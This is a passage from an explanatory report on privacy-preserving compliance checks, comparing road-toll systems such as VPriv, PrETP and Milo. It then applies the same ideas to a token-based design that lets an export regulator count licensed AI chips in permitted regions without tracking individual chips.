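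2. **Driving.** Her car uploads its time and position with a tag, and changes the tag every minute. The server doesn't know which car sent the data.
3. **Pricing.** At the end of the month, the server puts a price on each point and sends out a list of tags and prices from many cars. Anna's software finds her own tags and reports the total.
4. **Proof.** The software scrambles all the tags on the list with a secret function, shuffles them, and commits to the prices. The server then tosses a coin. On heads, the software reveals the function, and the server checks the scrambling. On tails, the software reveals the scrambled forms of Anna's tags, and the server adds up the matching price commitments.

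If the server could ask for both in the same round, it could work out which points were Anna's. By asking for only one per round, it still catches a false total at least half the time. After ten rounds, each with a new function, the chance that a false total goes undetected is at most 1 in 1,024.

The same method works for other facts about a journey. If a car uses each tag twice in a row, the server can calculate its speed between the two points and charge a "toll" for speeding.

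VPriv's weakness is the server's database of location points. The points have no names attached, but if only one car uses a country road at night, a neighbour could recognise which points are from that car. The cars also have to hide their network addresses when they upload, for example with Tor. Balasch and colleagues add that tracking software may be able to join unnamed points into routes.

### PrETP: the journey stays in the car

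In PrETP, a box in the car calculates the toll:

1. The box divides the journey into segments of, say, 1 km and looks up the price of each.
2. For each segment, it computes a hash of the place, the time and a random number, and a commitment to the price. It also proves in zero knowledge that the price is on the official list.
3. At the end of the month, it signs all these entries and sends them to the toll company with the total. The company adds up the commitments, as in the example.
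4. If a roadside camera has photographed the car, the company asks about that time and place. The box opens the one matching entry, and the company checks the place and the price.

Without the price proof, a driver could commit to a negative price. A single entry of minus €100 could cancel the whole bill, and a camera would be very unlikely to catch that kilometre. An earlier proposal by Wiebren de Jonge and Bart Jacobs used plain hashes, which a server cannot add up, so the driver would also have had to open subtotals for the day, week and month, which reveals more.

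The toll company still learns who the driver is, how many kilometres they drove and what they owe, and the amount owed can reveal the route. *The Phantom Tollbooth* (Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues, 2011) describes an extreme case in which each road costs twice as much as the one before. If three roads cost €1, €2 and €4 and Anna used each at most once, a bill of €5 means that she took the first and the third. Real price lists have many roads at the same price, so this is a minor problem. Drivers could hide the distance by sending dummy entries with a price of zero.

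### What the two systems cost

| | VPriv | PrETP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the journey data is | On the server, without names | In the car |
| Work for the driver's side | About 50 seconds a month on a 2009 computer | 33 minutes of computing for each hour of driving, on a very slow chip |
| Hardware to serve a million cars | About 21 processor cores | About 35 computers |
| What a driver opens after a sighting | One point | One segment |

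VPriv's figures are for ten rounds and a list of 10,000 points. A full list for a big city would be much longer, so each driver downloads only part of it and hides among fewer people. An existing general-purpose program for private computation ran out of memory with just 75 tags.

Balasch and colleagues built the PrETP box for $500 from ordinary parts and drove it 24 km through a city. With 2,048-bit keys, it could keep up only with a car averaging 57 km/h or less, which is too slow for a motorway. With 1,024-bit keys it could keep up at 350 km/h, but keys of that length are no longer considered safe. A faster chip, like those in today's phones, would solve the problem. The entries take up just under 2 MB a month with 1,024-bit keys, about as much as sending the raw positions would, and more with longer keys.

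PrETP looks like the better design because no server holds the journeys and the cars don't need anonymous connections. It needs more computation, but that matters less every year, while a database of everybody's movements is a risk for as long as it exists.

### How many checks are enough?

The cryptography guarantees that the total matches the entries, but a driver could switch the box off and leave journeys out. Both systems therefore rely on hidden cameras or police cars that record number plates at random. A driver whose car was seen must have a matching entry.

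Suppose that each item has a 1% chance of a check, independently of the others, and that *m* items are false or missing. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99ᵐ

| False items | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

The chance of detection doesn't depend on the total number of entries. With 300 false entries, it is about 95% whether the driver has 1,500 entries or 15,000. Random checks therefore usually catch people who cheat a lot but can easily miss a single lie.

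Popa and colleagues apply the same formula to minutes of driving. If a car has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked each minute, it takes about 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, to reach a 95% chance of at least one check. They give 598 minutes, which fits a 1 in 200 chance per minute. The average American car is on the road for about 28 hours a month, so a driver who always left the box off would probably be caught within the first month.

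Fines can make up for rare checks. A driver who hides ten segments at €0.20 each saves €2 and has a 10% chance of being caught, so a fine of just over €20 removes the expected profit. But Popa and colleagues cite evidence from law enforcement that a large fine deters people only if they think they have a real chance of being caught.

### What the checks reveal

Roadside checks create a separate location record that includes drivers' names. The cameras can't distinguish cheaters from honest drivers, so they photograph both equally often. If Anna drives 1,500 km a month and the authority checks 1% of her segments, it records her at about 15 places. For a 95% chance of catching someone who hides only 30 segments, the authority would have to check about 9.5% of each driver's segments, and it would record Anna about 140 times a month.

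In a simulation, Popa and colleagues replayed a year of journeys by 27 limousine drivers, mostly around Boston, and found that 20 well-placed police cars would see about 90% of the drivers' daily routes at least once. They present this as a sign that few checks are needed, but it also means that on about nine days out of ten, the police would know at least one place a driver had been. Limousines spend far longer on the road than most cars, so ordinary drivers would be seen less often. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that such systems protect privacy only if the cameras record a small share of journeys. The authority could also delete each sighting as soon as the driver has produced a matching entry, which Balasch and colleagues think European data protection law requires.

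In VPriv and PrETP, a check on a sighting also shows the driver where the camera was. Drivers already share the positions of speed cameras, and Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that they would map these cameras too and stop paying on every other road. The chance of a check on those roads would then be zero, whatever the formula gives for random checks. Putting cameras on bridges that nobody can avoid would not help, because the authority would then see nearly everyone.

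Their own system, Milo, changes how PrETP opens an entry. The box encrypts the details of each segment so that only a key specific to that place and time can unlock them. The authority gets the key for the place and time in its photograph through a blind exchange, much like a blind signature, so the box doesn't learn which key it handed over. If the key opens nothing, the driver did not declare the journey.

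A dishonest authority could use this exchange to ask about places where it has no camera, such as a clinic, without the driver noticing. Milo limits the damage by fixing the number of questions in advance. Milo also can't keep every camera secret, because a driver accused of cheating has a right to see the photograph.

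## Could a regulator check chip locations without receiving a location history?

An export authority that has licensed 10,000 chips needs to know whether they are still in permitted countries, but not which building each chip is in or on which days it was switched on. Researchers have suggested several ways to give the authority less information, but in most of them each chip still signs with its own key. If the chips used anonymous attestation instead, the authority could count them without being able to track individual chips.

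### What researchers have proposed

The simplest proposal is to ask only for a rough location. Brass and Aarne write in their IAPS report that knowing the country may be enough for some purposes, and that more precise locations may have privacy drawbacks. They present the check as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, not as unilateral monitoring.

Burga overstates the privacy of delay-based checks in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, calling them fully privacy preserving because they identify only an area tens to hundreds of miles across. Burga suggests monthly checks, and twelve replies a year signed with the same key still form a coarse location history.

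Someone other than the regulator could also keep the raw results. Avellar and Grunewald propose that manufacturers run the landmark servers, and suggest that independent auditors accredited by BIS could carry out checks, although no such accreditation exists yet. An auditor could run the ordinary signed check on all 10,000 chips and tell BIS only how many had passed. The auditor would then hold the full location history, and that history could leak or BIS could demand it.

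A processor that both sides trust could keep the location details inside the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites flexHEG for location checks with privacy features. Petrie and colleagues' proposed method for combining training receipts could also let thousands of devices jointly report that they are all in a permitted region. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such a device would take one to two years to develop for location checks, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not hidden a way to extract the keys.

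Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) come closest to a complete design in their draft internet standard, *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*. Under the draft, a server's TPM signs one statement covering both the server's software and its location. The location part can be a zero-knowledge proof that the server is inside an approved zone, so the verifier never receives the coordinates. They also advise against collecting or keeping precise locations unnecessarily.

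However, the signed statement has to include the TPM's public attestation key, so a verifier can recognise the server every time. The hash that Krishnan and colleagues say protects the device's identity hides little, because the key is in the same message. The position comes from a satellite receiver or a mobile network, and they acknowledge that the TPM will sign the position even if it is false.

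*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem for performance data but does not deal with location. Each GPU encrypts its readings and sends them through Tor to a separate server. The server adds up readings from many users without decrypting them, and the chip designer can decrypt only the totals. In the paper's simulation, one server costing about $6,000 a year could handle 100,000 GPUs. The paper also mentions anonymous attestation as an optional way to prove that readings come from real GPUs.

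### A design built from known parts

Reuel and colleagues list as an open question how to design TEEs that do not enable "unnecessarily-broad surveillance". No published design appears to combine anonymous attestation with a timed check of an AI chip's location. The design below does so using known techniques (DAA, delay-based verification and blind signatures), but nobody has built or tested it.

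Suppose a regulator has licensed 10,000 chips to a cloud company with data centres in Singapore, Johor and Kuala Lumpur. Other companies in the region also take part, and all the chips have credentials from the same issuer. A neutral organisation runs the landmarks. Once a quarter, each chip must show that it is within 1,500 km of Singapore, which rules out mainland China and Hainan. By the 100 km rule, the chip must reply to the landmark in Singapore within 15 ms.

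1. Before export, the issuer gives each licensed chip one DAA credential and records which chips have joined.
2. At the start of the quarter, the chip computes its epoch pseudonym. All landmarks use the same base, so the chip has the same pseudonym at each of them until the quarter ends. The chip also makes a temporary signing key and uses DAA to certify this key under the pseudonym.
3. The landmark sends about 20 nonces, one at a time, and the chip signs each with the temporary key. The slow DAA calculation is already finished, so it doesn't delay the replies. If the fastest takes 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km.
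4. The owner's server picks a long random serial number and blinds its hash. The chip signs this request with its temporary key. The landmark checks that the pseudonym has not yet received a token this quarter, then signs the blinded number. It uses a key that stands for "within 1,500 km of Singapore, first quarter of 2027" and is the same for every chip.
5. The owner removes the blinding. At the end of the quarter, it sends all its tokens to the regulator, who checks the signatures, rejects repeated serial numbers and counts the rest.

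The landmark's check in step 4 stops one chip from collecting 60 tokens, and the regulator's check in step 5 stops the owner from submitting one token 60 times. Multiple landmarks need a shared list of pseudonyms, or a chip could collect a token from each.

Owners could still lend each other tokens, but this doesn't help them if every company has to hand in one token per chip, because the lender would then have too few for its own chips. The issuer should give credentials only to chips that the regulator counts, because a company with exempt chips would otherwise have spare tokens to lend.

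### What each party learns

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Which chips have joined | When or where they answer |
| Landmark operator | Pseudonym, time, greatest possible distance and network address of each reply | The chip's serial number; which token it received |
| Owner | Everything about its own chips | Anything about other companies' chips |
| Regulator | How many valid tokens the company has for that region and quarter | Which chips answered, when, and from which site |

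The regulator's information is also coarser than the landmark's. The landmark placed the chip within 400 km, but its token says only 1,500 km.

If the regulator and the landmark operator pooled their records, the blind signatures would still prevent them from matching a token to a pseudonym. But all the tokens come from one company, and the landmark may have recorded a similar number of pseudonyms at that company's network addresses. The regulator and operator could then work out roughly how many chips were at each site and when the chips answered. The owner's privacy depends heavily on who runs the landmarks and how soon the operator deletes its records.

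The operator can delete times, distances and addresses as soon as it has signed a token, but it has to keep the pseudonyms until the regulator accepts the count. Prompt deletion matters because the June version of the Chip Security Act might let the Commerce Department demand information from a landmark operator.

### When 60 tokens are missing

At the end of March, the company hands in 9,940 valid tokens for its 10,000 chips. Some of the other 60 have probably broken. Avellar and Grunewald's replacement rate of 0.45% a year comes from A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States. At that rate, the expected number of replacements in a quarter is:

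10,000 × 0.0045 ÷ 4 ≈ 11

Sixty is far more than expected. If chips failed independently at this rate, fewer than 1% of quarters would have more than 20 failures. But the rate is only a rough guide, because 0.45% of the centre's 1,056 GPUs is about five a year. Chips also go offline in groups. Many servers hold eight GPUs, so six servers waiting for a spare part would account for 48 of the remaining 49. The regulator has good reason to ask about the 60 chips but no proof that anyone has smuggled them.

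A careful smuggler would keep the number of chips it reported broken within the normal range. If the company sold ten chips a quarter and reported them as broken, it could divert 40 a year without standing out. The regulator could require the company to hand over its broken chips, which would reveal the serial numbers of about 45 chips a year.

The check is also slow. A chip could answer on 1 January and leave for China the next day, and the regulator would not notice until the second quarter's tokens were due at the end of June. Monthly periods, as in Burga's proposal, would cut this delay from six months to about two. But the regulator would then receive twelve counts a year instead of four and could see more precisely when the company gained or lost chips.

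### Finding the missing chips

The tokens don't show which chips are missing, so the company has to name them. A list of 60 serial numbers is not enough, because the company could name the wrong chips. Suppose 11 chips are broken and the company has secretly sold the other 49. It could list 49 chips that are still in its data centre in place of the sold ones, and claim they had been switched off all quarter. An inspector who checked would find 49 working chips, and nobody would search for the sold ones.

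To prevent this, each chip the company names must sign an ordinary, identified attestation report that includes its pseudonym for the quarter. The chip can recompute this pseudonym at any time. The landmark operator then checks whether the pseudonym received a token. If it did, the company has named the wrong chip.

A broken chip can't sign anything, so the company has to hand it over. If the company can neither show a chip nor hand it over, the regulator has the chip's serial number and can start an investigation. The issuer can also keep a revocation list like EPID's and add the chip's pseudonym from when it joined, so that the chip can't get tokens in later quarters.

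By the end, the regulator has identified 60 chips, and the other 9,940 are still anonymous. If the company refuses to cooperate, the regulator may have to identify all 10,000. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would be sensible here too. Otherwise a regulator could use a small shortfall as an excuse to collect data on every chip.

### Addresses, buildings and copied keys

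The landmark receives the network address behind each reply, and large companies often register addresses in their own names, so an address can identify the company. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip users could report which internet providers they use, and that the providers could supply details of their networks, to cross-check the timing. This would make it harder to fake a location but would reveal much of what the pseudonym hides.

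Hiding the address adds delay. When McDougall and colleagues sent their GPU data through Tor, 70% of requests finished in under two seconds and 90% in under eight. At 100 km per millisecond, a reply after two seconds could come from 200,000 km away. That is five times the Earth's circumference, so the delay can't show where on Earth the chip is.

A single relay in the same region would work better than the one in the earlier example, which was 1,000 km away and made the measurement useless. If the relay were 200 km from both the chip and the landmark, the round trip would take at least 4 ms, leaving up to 11 ms for everything else. The landmark would see only the relay's address, which several companies could share. There is time for a relay because the permitted region is so large. A check that had to distinguish Singapore from Johor would leave no time for one.

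A pseudonym can't hide a data centre building. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and public information as supplements to other checks, and Krishnan and colleagues argue that a data centre's location is typically not sensitive because it may already be on public record. They therefore consider raw coordinates appropriate for data centres and a zero-knowledge proof unnecessary. They are probably right about the address, but a satellite image doesn't show how many licensed chips are inside, or whether 500 of them went offline in March. The token design can keep those details about each site from the regulator when a company has several sites in a region. If it has only one, the region's chip count is also the site's.

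The design protects against copied keys no better than an ordinary check does. A decoy with a diverted chip's key would collect a token every quarter, so the count would stay at 10,000. Tee and Happel try to prevent this attack. Since each pseudonym gets only one token, a smuggler would have to extract a separate key for every diverted chip. Theft of the issuer's key would be much worse, because the thief could create unlimited credentials.

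Adding a hardware fingerprint to the timing, as in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, could expose a decoy but would give each chip a permanent identifier again. A tamper-proof enclosure like flexHEG's suits this design better because it protects the key without identifying the chip. Nvidia's current GPUs would need at least new firmware to use DAA.

### Tracing one chip

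Suppose investigators hear that a chip with a certain serial number is in Shenzhen. With identified reporting, BIS could look up when the chip last responded and from roughly where. In the token design, the landmark operator has only pseudonyms and cannot tell which belonged to this chip. If the investigators seize the chip and it still works, it can recompute its old pseudonyms, and the operator can look for them in any records it has kept. With only a serial number, the investigators would have to start with the company that bought the chip.

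The token design largely rules out two uses that Brass and Aarne see for location checks: finding stolen chips and noticing when a chip has moved. But they expect regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips, such as those from one buyer or shipping company, over individual ones. The issuer could allow this by giving each shipment its own credential group. Each reply would then reveal which shipment the chip came from, leaving fewer chips that could have sent it.

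### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

Even when all 10,000 chips are in the right place, a company that could not legally import them can be using them remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centres could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where exporting the same chips would have required a licence.

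In November 2026 BIS restricted this practice with the same rule that introduced licences for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS (2026) said that the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains the main provisions, which took effect on 19 November:

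- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in the export rules. Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
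- The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

Burga equates 26.9 million TPP with 1,700 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A company with 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit by renting out less than 8% of its fleet to a Chinese developer. Every chip would still receive its token, and identified location reports would also look normal.

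BIS needs to know about customers to enforce this rule. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, and rate them as moderately effective and relatively invasive. An auditor could limit the disclosure by reading the customer list and telling BIS only whether the total for restricted companies was below 12 million TPP. The auditor would still have to find out who owned each customer, which shell companies can make very difficult.

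### Comparing the ways to check

The table compares four methods for the same 10,000 chips, of which the company has diverted 49. In the random inspection, an auditor picks 500 serial numbers and asks to see those chips. Each diverted chip has a 5% chance of being among them, so the probability of asking for at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 92%. With 100 serial numbers, this falls to 39%. Spot checks on toll roads can also easily miss a small number of violations when there are few checks.

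| Method | Enforcement value | What the regulator receives | Who else holds a location history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tokens | Medium: shows how many chips are missing, but the company has to help find them | One count a quarter, then the identities of the 60 missing chips | The landmark operator, under pseudonyms, until it deletes its records |
| Identified reporting | High: shows which chips stopped answering and when | Every dated reply from every chip, or 3.65 million a year with daily checks | The landmark operator, by chip |
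| Identified checks by an auditor who reports a count | High if the auditor is honest and competent | One count a quarter, then the identities of the missing chips | The auditor, by chip |
| Random inspection of 500 chips | Medium: likely to find a diversion, but not its full size | 500 serial numbers, the sites' addresses and whatever the inspector sees there | Nobody |

None of these methods detects remote rental. Copied keys can defeat the first three, and convincing replicas can defeat an inspection. The ratings are judgements. Avellar and Grunewald call delay-based checks "not invasive" and on-site inspections "invasive" based on the access each check requires, not the records it leaves.

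Identified reporting is the strongest of the four against ordinary smuggling, and recent chips already have the keys for it. It makes most sense for buyers or regions where BIS has specific reasons to suspect diversion. For routine checks on companies with a good record, an auditor's count would be the easiest way to give BIS less data, because it needs no new cryptography. The token design is worth its extra complexity mainly where owners don't trust any auditor that BIS would accept, which may be true of foreign governments and their cloud providers. It would still need occasional inspections by serial number, because an inspector who asks to see a particular chip might discover that a decoy had been collecting its tokens.
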